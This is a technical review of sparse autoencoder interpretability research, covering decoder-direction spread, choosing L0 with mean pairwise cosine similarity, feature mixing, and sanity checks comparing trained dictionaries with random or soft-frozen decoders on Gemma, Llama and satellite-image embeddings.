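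There are also theoretical reasons to consider more than the angles between decoder directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions can vary independently of the similarity of their activations, even when reconstruction is perfect. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that how much one latent's output triggers another depends on the encoder as well as on these angles.

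*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) penalises this cross-triggering directly. Its autoencoder has general latents, each with its own group of more specific ones, and the penalty reduces the overlap between each general latent's encoder row and the decoder directions of the other general latents. Specific latents under the same parent can stay close. When the researchers removed the penalty in a small test on Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary vectors, they saw no obvious loss of interpretability or hierarchy, though they compared the results by reading examples and could have missed a modest effect. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead latents, the opposite of what happened with OrtSAE and in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

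If redundant firing is the real fault, a penalty could apply only to close latents that fire on the same input. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty. For each active latent, it finds the most similar other latent active on the same input and, if their cosine similarity $s$ exceeds a margin $\mu$, adds $(s-\mu)^2$ to the penalty. Related latents can then stay close if they fire on different inputs, which suits features that really are close together. The full method's directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six other autoencoders, but the method also replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

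When the latent for "short" completely absorbs "starts with S", the two never fire together, so the restricted penalty doesn't apply to them, however close their directions are. It also misses latents that divide one feature's inputs between them. C²R penalises both cases, but it would also penalise two distinct features with moderately similar directions, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Decoder angles and co-firing are not enough to distinguish two such features from two fragments of one feature. Distinguishing them requires evidence about what the latents represent or how they affect the network's output.

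## Using decoder similarity to choose how many latents should fire

Researchers can also use direction spread as a diagnostic, computing it on finished dictionaries rather than training on it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use mean pairwise similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$, to choose L0. They argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present in an input, and that decoder directions overlap least at that value. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser code and a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on data with known features are the strongest evidence that spread can track quality.

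### What happens when too few latents can fire

The smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at this solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another. When the correlations with $f_0$ were negative, the latents picked up a negative component of $f_0$ instead.

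Mixing helps because the autoencoder can't fire a latent for every feature in the input. Suppose an input contains $f_0$ and $f_1$, but only the latent for $f_1$ fires. If that latent's direction includes a little of $f_0$, it also reconstructs part of $f_0$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as a form of feature hedging, in which an autoencoder mixes correlated features because it lacks the resources to represent them separately. They expect negative correlations to do the most harm in language, where most topics rarely appear together. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" just because the two seldom occur in the same text.

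A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it again learned every feature exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and those for common features were the worst affected. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

The forum post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests why the two errors differ, using 20 features and a true L0 of 5. When L0 was 4, the feature that correlated with all the others lost its own latent, and its direction appeared in all the other latents. When L0 was 6 or 8, many latents were wrong, but they shared no such component. An autoencoder that can fire more latents than it needs has several ways to reconstruct the input perfectly, so the loss doesn't favour the correct one.

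### Reconstruction favours the wrong dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features, so they could build the correct dictionary by hand and compare it with the trained one. With an L0 of 5 on the 50-feature data, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents barely resembled the features.

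They also prove that this isn't a quirk of the example. The theorem covers a TopK autoencoder that has one latent per feature, perpendicular features, no offsets, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. If some inputs contain more than $K$ features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent will leave it. The proof tilts the latent for feature $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

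$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

On inputs where both features are present but only latent $i$ fires, the squared error in the plane of these two features is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. For a small tilt, this error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while any increase on other inputs is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If both strengths are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on the inputs where latent $j$ is shut out. It rises by 0.02 where both latents fire and by 0.01 where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent. However rare the first kind of input is, a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

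The theorem predicts more mixing than the experiments found. It implies that any two features that occur together mix positively if one latent sometimes fires without the other. But in the five-feature data, the uncorrelated features didn't mix even though they occurred together in 16% of inputs, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. A remark after the proof attributes the negative mixing to the sign of $m_i m_j$, but both strengths are positive, so their product can't be negative.

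A likely explanation is that the autoencoders in the experiments had offsets. A decoder offset can supply the average missing amount of a feature, so a latent helps only by predicting when more or less than that is missing, which depends on correlation. The experiments also used BatchTopK, which doesn't fix the number of latents that fire on each input. The theorem explains why mixing features can improve reconstruction, but the experiments are better evidence of which features mix.

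Papers that propose a new design usually plot its reconstruction against L0 and treat the design with the higher curve as better. The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* points out that, on the 50-feature data, this comparison would favour a badly mixed dictionary over the correct one. A small loss of explained variance, like OrtSAE's, may therefore come from removing mixtures that ordinary training had used to improve reconstruction. The plot can't distinguish this from a failure to represent something. On larger synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found that Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but Matryoshka had the best features.

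Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, turn the conflict into a general trade-off. They measure polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one latent, by comparing each latent's direction with the true concept directions $v_\ell$:

$$P = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that matches one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. Unlike direction spread, this measure ignores redundancy, so a dictionary of exact copies can have a perfect score. The researchers then ask how low L0 can go while reconstruction error and $P$ stay within given limits. A stricter limit on $P$ cannot allow a lower L0, because it leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from.

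This general result allows the cost of monosemanticity to be zero. In the 50-feature experiment, it was zero at an L0 of 11, where training found the correct dictionary without any extra constraint. Mencattini and colleagues show when the cost is positive in a model with three perpendicular concepts and two latents, both of which may fire. Suppose the latents represent concepts $j$ and $k$. Replacing the latent for $j$ with one for $i$ and $j$ together lowers the error if

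$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. The joint latent gains on inputs that contain both $i$ and $j$, and loses on those that contain $j$ without $i$.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude from such inequalities that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy. Their model has no offsets either, so the conclusion may not apply to ordinary autoencoders. The five-feature experiment is evidence against the conclusion, at least for autoencoders with enough latents for every feature. Mencattini and colleagues also tested the trade-off on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, and found that when they penalised polysemanticity, the autoencoders either used more active latents or had a larger error.

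### Why overlap is lowest at the true L0

A researcher studying a language model can't compute $P$ or build the correct dictionary, because both require the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. They trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data at L0 values from 2 to 25, with five random seeds for each. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11.

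Their theoretical justification considers perpendicular features $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and one more feature, $g$, which is perpendicular to all of them. In the correct dictionary, latent $i$ has the direction $f_i$, so every cosine is zero. If latent $i$ mixes in an amount $\gamma_i$ of $g$, its direction becomes

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i\,g$$

and the cosine between two latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Latents that share a component therefore overlap even though their own features are perpendicular. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative mixtures from cancelling out in the average.

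Because the overlap is a product of two mixing amounts, slight mixing changes $c_{\text{dec}}$ very little. In a language model, the directions also have some random overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that systematic mixing typically outweighs this random overlap, but that depends on the amount of mixing. In 2,304 dimensions, a shared component of 0.1 raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ only about a tenth above its value for random directions.

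Many latents must also share the same component, since $c_{\text{dec}}$ barely changes when only isolated pairs of latents have close decoder directions. $c_{\text{dec}}$ is useful for choosing L0 because an L0 that is too low affects nearly all latents at once and mixes the same common features into many of them.

The theorem doesn't explain why $c_{\text{dec}}$ should rise when L0 is too high, because the mixtures then have no common component. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is fairly flat when L0 is just above the correct value, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding an upper limit.

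The argument also depends on the true features being perpendicular. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that correlations between contexts give language models highly overlapping dictionaries. If the network's features overlap, the correct dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ above the random level, and a wrong dictionary could score lower. Comparing autoencoders across L0 values might still work, because they are all trained on the same activations and the overlap between the true features is the same for each. However, too low an L0 can make a trained dictionary overlap even when the true features are perpendicular, so overlap in the dictionary doesn't prove that the features overlap.

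The synthetic experiments described so far also gave each dictionary one latent per feature. In the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked what to aim for if a language model has almost infinitely many features, most of them rare. The post's author replied that dictionary size and L0 are separate settings, and that only a small number of features should be active on any input, however many exist. But a dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated features, much as an L0 that is too low does, and one that is too wide may have latents for combinations such as "red triangle", or duplicate latents. An L0 chosen with $c_{\text{dec}}$ is at best the right L0 for that dictionary size, and some latents may still be wrong.

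### Where the measures point in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the diagnostic on BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained at many L0 values on layers 5, 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained some on Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta. They compared the results with those from more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

Alongside $c_{\text{dec}}$, they computed a second measure, the projection score, which uses activations as well as the decoder. For every input in a batch, they took its dot product with every decoder direction, sorted all the results from highest to lowest, and recorded the value at a fixed rank. An arbitrary input lacks most features, so most clean latents should have a dot product near zero with it. A latent that mixes many features is more likely to have a large dot product, because the input probably contains some of them. On the 50-feature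 data, the projection score was also lowest at an L0 of 11.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the projection score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250. At layer 5, it fell steeply until L0 reached about 200 and then stayed nearly flat, with its minimum somewhere on the flat part. Sparse probing also worked best near 200, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend choosing the L0 at the bend in the curve instead of at the minimum. The minimum was clearer for the Llama autoencoders, and the bend and the best probing results were again near 200. The minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ was close to these values, though perhaps slightly lower.

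The measures agree well at low L0, where both are high and probing results are poor, but only approximately near the best L0. At layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ matched probing with one latent reasonably well but matched probing with 16 latents less well, while the projection score matched probing with 16 latents better. The bend is also chosen by eye, so knowing where probing peaks could influence where it is placed. The evidence supports an L0 of around 200 over 50 for these dictionaries, but it doesn't show that 200 is better than 250.

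A single best L0 may not exist for a real dictionary. At an L0 of 750, most of the dot products at layer 12 were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. The results for JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, fit this explanation. They did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0, and their projection score had a clear minimum at only one of the ranks tested.

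Sparse probing is also an imperfect standard for judging the diagnostic. Mencattini and colleagues tested it and eight other SAEBench measures on pairs of autoencoders in which one was at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. Under their trade-off, the one with the better figures should be at least as polysemantic. Among TopK autoencoders for Gemma, sparse probing scores contradicted this in 35% of pairs, the lowest rate of the nine measures, compared with 89% for automated interpretability. Among ReLU autoencoders, the rate for sparse probing was 71%.

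These percentages are hard to interpret, because the trade-off applies only to the best possible autoencoder within each limit, and trained ones can be worse. On the 50-feature data, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 was more mixed than one with an L0 of 11, so an accurate measure could break the rule there. The audit, which did not include $c_{\text{dec}}$, gives some reason to prefer sparse probing to automated interpretability when choosing L0 for TopK dictionaries, but is weak evidence about either measure's accuracy.

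If the estimate of 200 to 250 is right, many published dictionaries fire too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The OrtSAE experiments at layer 12 of Gemma used L0 values from 25 to 130, with dictionaries twice as wide. Some of the clustering that OrtSAE's penalty removed may therefore have come from too low an L0, and raising L0 might have removed it without a penalty. Training autoencoders with and without the penalty at an L0 of 200 to 250 would test this.

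### From diagnostic to training target

All of this evidence compares dictionaries of one design that differ in L0. It doesn't show that $c_{\text{dec}}$ can be used to choose between designs or training objectives, which may change the cosines for other reasons. When the loss also changes, a low L0 doesn't always go with more overlap. In the study by Braun and colleagues, the end-to-end dictionary had both the lowest L0 and the widest spread, although they measured spread by nearest-neighbour similarity rather than $c_{\text{dec}}$.

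Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used $c_{\text{dec}}$ to adjust L0 automatically during training. Every 100 training steps, their procedure changes L0, measures how $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds, and moves L0 in the direction that lowers $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The measure is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0, and is nearly flat above the best L0, so the procedure can easily overshoot.

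If the procedure lowers L0 too far, the autoencoder may not recover. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder on the 50-feature data with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, it learned the correct features, but when they started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The procedure therefore has to approach the best L0 from above.

In this procedure, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is used only to choose L0, and the decoder still learns from reconstruction. A penalty on cosines changes the decoder directly, which could break the link between overlap and mixing. A two-feature example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof helps show how. Only one latent may fire per input, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The first feature appears alone in 40% of inputs, both appear in 40%, and neither appears in the other 20%. The correct dictionary has an average squared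 error of 0.40 because it misses one feature whenever both are present.

Now rotate both decoder directions by 45°:

$$d_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both latents are now equal mixtures, but their directions are still perpendicular, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, as it is for the correct dictionary. The average error is only 0.20, because $d_1$ reconstructs the two features together perfectly and either latent reconstructs $f_1$ alone with an error of 0.5. A training loss that combines reconstruction error with a penalty on cosines would therefore be lower for the mixed dictionary, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would not show the mixing.

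The diagnostic works on ordinary dictionaries because their training doesn't act on the cosines directly, so the mixing caused by a low L0 shows up in them. A decoder penalty pushes training to remove the overlap, and the rotated example shows that this can happen while the mixing remains. The claim that it would also happen in a language model is an inference, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train any of their dictionaries with such a penalty. OrtSAE has a wider spread than Matryoshka but more absorption, which is consistent with the concern.

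A decoder penalty can also leave faults in the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a latent's decoder direction can closely match a true feature while the latent almost never fires for it, because TopK selects other latents instead. Across the two autoencoders it examined, the closeness of the match correlated at 0.66 with how specific the effects of removing the latent were. A close match was therefore informative, but it didn't guarantee that the latent functioned as its direction suggested.

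A researcher could test the inference directly on the 50-feature data by training autoencoders with a decoder penalty at L0 values from 2 to 25, comparing their latents with the true features, and checking whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ is still lowest at an L0 of 11. If $c_{\text{dec}}$ is low at every L0 tested but the latents are still mixed at an L0 of 5, the penalty has made $c_{\text{dec}}$ useless for choosing L0.

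## Random decoders: wide spread without learned directions

The rotated two-feature dictionary kept its directions perpendicular while mixing both features into each latent. The same thing can happen to a dictionary of any size. If one rotation $R$ acts on every decoder direction, the cosine between any two of them stays the same:

$$(Rd_i)\cdot(Rd_j) = d_i^\top R^\top R\,d_j = d_i\cdot d_j$$

Nearest-neighbour similarity, mean pairwise similarity and the clustering coefficient depend only on the cosines between decoder directions, so rotating all the directions together changes none of them. The composition rate does not change either, because a meta-SAE can rebuild the rotated directions equally well from rotated parts. But the rotation does not move the network's features, so the decoder directions no longer match them.

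### A rotated pentagon

For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a dictionary can have one latent pointing exactly along each feature. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.31 and mean pairwise similarity is 0.56. Rotating the dictionary by 36° changes neither measure of spread, but it puts each decoder direction halfway between two features, with a cosine of 0.81 to both. Every latent then responds equally to two features.

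The damage appears in the reconstruction error only if the number of active latents is limited. Before the turn, one latent exactly reproduced a feature that was active alone, but afterwards the best single latent leaves 35% of the feature's squared length unexplained. The two latents on either side of the feature can still reproduce it exactly if both fire, each with an activation of 0.62, so an autoencoder with twice the L0 would have no reconstruction error.

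A random rotation preserves the angles between decoder directions, and so their spread, but in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B it destroys almost all of their alignment with features. If 65,536 decoder directions each match a feature exactly, the rotation lowers a feature's closest match from a cosine of 1 to about 0.09, the value for random directions. Wide spread is therefore no evidence that a dictionary's directions are related to the network. That evidence has to come from measures that use the activations, and several of those are easier to score well on than they appear.

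### Three ways to restrict learning

A direct test would rotate a trained decoder and train a new encoder for it. The nearest published experiment starts from random directions instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whose two lead authors also led the work on OrtSAE, compares ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The encoder learns as usual.
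- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has gone further.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so chance determines which inputs excite each latent most. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The team trained each version on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and settings as its unrestricted counterpart. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. If the usual scores reflect learned features, the unrestricted dictionaries should score much higher.

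There were two kinds of random directions. Evenly random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Matched directions follow the covariance of the activations, so more of them point where the activations vary most. The table gives average scores over three seeds at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

| Design | Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
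|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder, even | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| | Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder, even | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
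| | Frozen decoder, even | 0.457 | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.591 |
| | Frozen decoder, matched | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| | Frozen encoder, even | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

### What each restriction costs

The abstract says that the restricted versions match trained autoencoders, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions, and no single one came close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. The frozen decoder was the best of the restricted versions on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one on RAVEL but was worse at probing.

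The soft-frozen decoder did best overall. Its BatchTopK version had an automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one, although this comparison uses a single run and 200 latents per dictionary. Its explained variance was 0.07 lower than the trained version's, and its RAVEL score was no lower.

Freezing the decoder completely reduced performance far more. For JumpReLU, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, even with matched directions. The RAVEL score fell from 0.72 to between 0.55 and 0.59. Half of that score measures whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The frozen decoders kept only a quarter to two-fifths of the trained dictionaries' advantage above that baseline.

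At the other two sites, in layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, trained and restricted dictionaries all scored close to 0.5 on RAVEL, so Shi and colleagues treat layer 12 as the only informative comparison for editing. Across all three sites, the trained dictionary did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per version, the significance tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

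Of the two frozen decoders, the one with less spread usually reconstructed better. Evenly random directions have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.09 at this size, slightly below OrtSAE's. Matched directions must lie closer together, because they are concentrated in the region that the activations use. The matched version still explained more variance in five of the six comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.16. In the sixth, on Llama with JumpReLU, it explained none, evidently because training had failed.

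### A trained encoder behind random directions

When the decoder is frozen at random directions, the encoder still learns when to fire each latent. The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, not on the decoder directions. A good probing score from a frozen decoder therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful detectors while the decoder directions remain random. Reconstruction and RAVEL do use the decoder, and their scores fell most.

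In the opposite case, the encoder was frozen, so random weights determined what the latents responded to. Roughly 30% of the BatchTopK latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Examples from restricted dictionaries include latents for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words about kindness. The team suggests that dictionary size inflates probing scores, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will track any given concept by chance.

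Interpretability scores can also be high when the network itself is random, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders trained on randomly initialised Pythia models got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. A random network has learned nothing from text, so the readable latents must reflect patterns in the input that remain after random processing.

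The disadvantage of random directions is clearer when L0 can vary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses random decoders as a control on vision models. In every setting, the random decoders needed more active latents than trained dictionaries and still left more of the variance unexplained. Their L0 ranged from 389 to 1,177, whereas the densest trained dictionaries had an L0 of 552. As in the pentagon, an autoencoder has to combine more directions when its directions miss the features.

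### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen results are the most striking, but the restriction still leaves considerable room for learning. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its random start lets a direction turn by up to 37°, so it can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a learned direction perpendicular to it. This allows a cosine of at least 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

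The team argues that these dictionaries cannot have learned the network's features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 1 in $10^{315}$. This rules out a close match but not a partial one, and a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature has still learned a great deal about that feature's direction.

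The team's tests of stricter limits show how much the learned part matters. The last row below is the frozen decoder, whose evenly random directions cannot move.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
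| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing a learned part of just 0.31 closed about three-fifths of the gap to the trained dictionary on explained variance and three-quarters of the gap on RAVEL. It did not improve probing, as expected, because that measure ignores the decoder. The drop at the end of the table suggests that a modest amount of learning provides most of the benefit. The team instead interprets the stability between 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that the scores barely depend on learned directions.

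A soft-frozen decoder doesn't have to stay well spread either. Two directions that start perpendicular can turn towards each other until their cosine is 0.96. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained a free and a soft-frozen dictionary on Gemma-2-2B and found median nearest-neighbour similarities of 0.207 and 0.122, apparently in that order. If so, the restriction kept the directions further apart than free training did, but still closer together than random ones. A released Gemma Scope dictionary had a median of 0.272.

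### Lazy training

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, against 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The team hypothesizes that this is lazy training, a term from neural network theory for when small changes to the starting weights are enough to lower the loss. If so, much of what looks like feature discovery is the encoder choosing well among nearly random directions. The team does not claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

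The observation covers only the first tenth of training, and later evidence suggests that directions keep moving. In Noël's free dictionary, the median cosine between a direction and its starting position had fallen to 0.231 by the end of training. In the soft-frozen dictionary, the median was 0.800, exactly the limit, so at least half of the directions had moved as far as the restriction allowed. They would not have moved that far if the autoencoder had needed only tiny adjustments.

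*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) directly compared the two timescales in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20. At that point, decoders from different seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries, but their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at a mean max cosine similarity of 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. Dictionaries for Pythia-410M eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. These results support the first half of the hypothesis, since good reconstruction came before reproducible directions, but not the idea that training ends at that stage.

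A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off could therefore publish a nearly random dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes low-compute runs in which reconstruction looked converged but agreement between seeds was within 1.5% of the random value. Measuring direction spread would not reveal the problem, because a decoder that has barely changed from its random initialization is about as well spread as a dictionary can be.

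### Could groups of latents carry the structure?

One objection to the experiment is that it may be wrong to judge latents one at a time. A group of latents could represent a feature together even if none of them points along it, and a soft-frozen decoder allows this. Suppose five latents each combine 0.6 of the same feature direction with 0.8 of their own random starting direction. One latent alone leaves 64% of the feature's squared length unexplained. All five firing together leave about 26%, because the shared parts add up while the random parts point in unrelated directions. The latents in such a group would have cosines of about 0.36 with each other, so representing features this way would narrow the spread.

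*Sanity Checks* answers the objection by pointing out that researchers label, edit and remove latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents mean something only in groups would fail at its main uses. It also compares probing with five latents, where the best restricted version fell only 3.0% to 7.9% short of the trained one.

The first answer is strong, but the second is weaker because the comparison again uses the best restricted version each time. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the soft-frozen dictionary did 9% worse than the trained one when the test used one latent and 15% worse when it used five. Training seems to help latents complement each other, which a test of single latents would largely miss. Five latents are also too few to test whether larger groups share a part of the activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents.

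### Which tests separate trained from random?

Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from those with frozen decoders. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The test is whether editing a few latents has the same effect as swapping in the activation from a sentence with other names. Dictionaries with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones. Like RAVEL, the task requires the decoder to write something useful, but it also limits how many latents an edit can change.

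The evidence from removing latents is less settled. Noël found that removing a latent from the free dictionary changed the model's predictions 1.19 times as much as removing one from the soft-frozen dictionary, but warns that such ratios depend on how they are measured. In one comparison, removing the rarest latents of a trained dictionary had 0.68 times the effect of removing equally rare latents from a random one. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activation, the ratio rose to 1.69.

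Chanin audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. According to Shi and colleagues, rescoring the same dictionary with a new seed changed some probing scores by about 0.2%, but one version of targeted probe perturbation by 23%. In some settings, both measures also got worse as training went on.

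The case for C²R and Matryoshka autoencoders over OrtSAE rested on these two measures and on absorption, so this weakens part of it. Both scored several times higher than OrtSAE on targeted probe perturbation, a gap that noise of that size can't easily explain, but a higher score may not mean a better dictionary. The audit did not test the absorption measure, so it doesn't affect the finding that Matryoshka has less absorption despite its narrower spread.

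### Satellite images: coverage with and without a learned decoder

None of these comparisons measures concept coverage, which wide spread is supposed to improve. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) measured it outside language in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel of land. They took their concepts, such as cropland, soil types and roads, from published maps. Their dictionaries had 1,024 latents and an L0 of 16.

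Learning the decoder directions of a BatchTopK dictionary reduced the unexplained variance from 22%, with a frozen random decoder, to 2.7%. The frozen decoder still left less unexplained than the first 16 principal components (the 16 perpendicular directions along which the data vary most), which left 30%. It did better because it used a different set of 16 directions for each pixel.

Random directions do this well only because 64 dimensions are few enough for 1,024 directions to cover. On Tessera, a similar model with 128 dimensions, the frozen decoder explained 53% of the variance and the trained one 92%. On two models with 768 dimensions and about 16 active latents, frozen decoders explained 12% and 15%, compared with 87% and 65% for trained ones. Language models have still more dimensions, which makes a random direction less likely to be close to a useful one.

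Benson and colleagues measured coverage by counting the map classes that at least one latent could detect. For each latent and class, they computed the probability that the latent activates more strongly on a random pixel of the class than on a random pixel outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance. Values below 0.5 are subtracted from 1, so a latent that activates less on water than elsewhere can still detect water. A class is covered if the value for its best latent reaches a threshold. This count is simpler than the F1-based coverage score for board games.

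| Representation of AlphaEarth | Classes covered at 0.60, of 159 | Classes covered at 0.65, of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| 64 principal components | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK | 140 | 116 |
| BatchTopK, frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |
| ReLU | 111 | 87 |

Among comparable dictionaries, trained BatchTopK covers 140 classes, the frozen decoder 129 and the untrained dictionary 120, which is the order one would hope for. Each figure comes from one run, so the gap of 11 between the first two could change with another seed. The last two are more useful for judging spread because both have random decoder directions and therefore the same expected spread. Training the encoder raised coverage by 9 classes at the lower threshold and 22 at the higher one, and direction spread cannot account for any of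 that difference.

Coverage is not enough either, as the rest of the table shows. The trained ReLU dictionary covered fewer classes than the untrained random one, and the original 64 numbers covered more than any sparse autoencoder. The threshold favours dense representations. A latent that is zero on most pixels can reach the 0.60 threshold only by firing on at least a fifth of a class's pixels, while one of the original numbers varies across all pixels and can weakly track many classes. The median original number was aligned with 12 of 20 broad groups of concepts, so it did not separate them.

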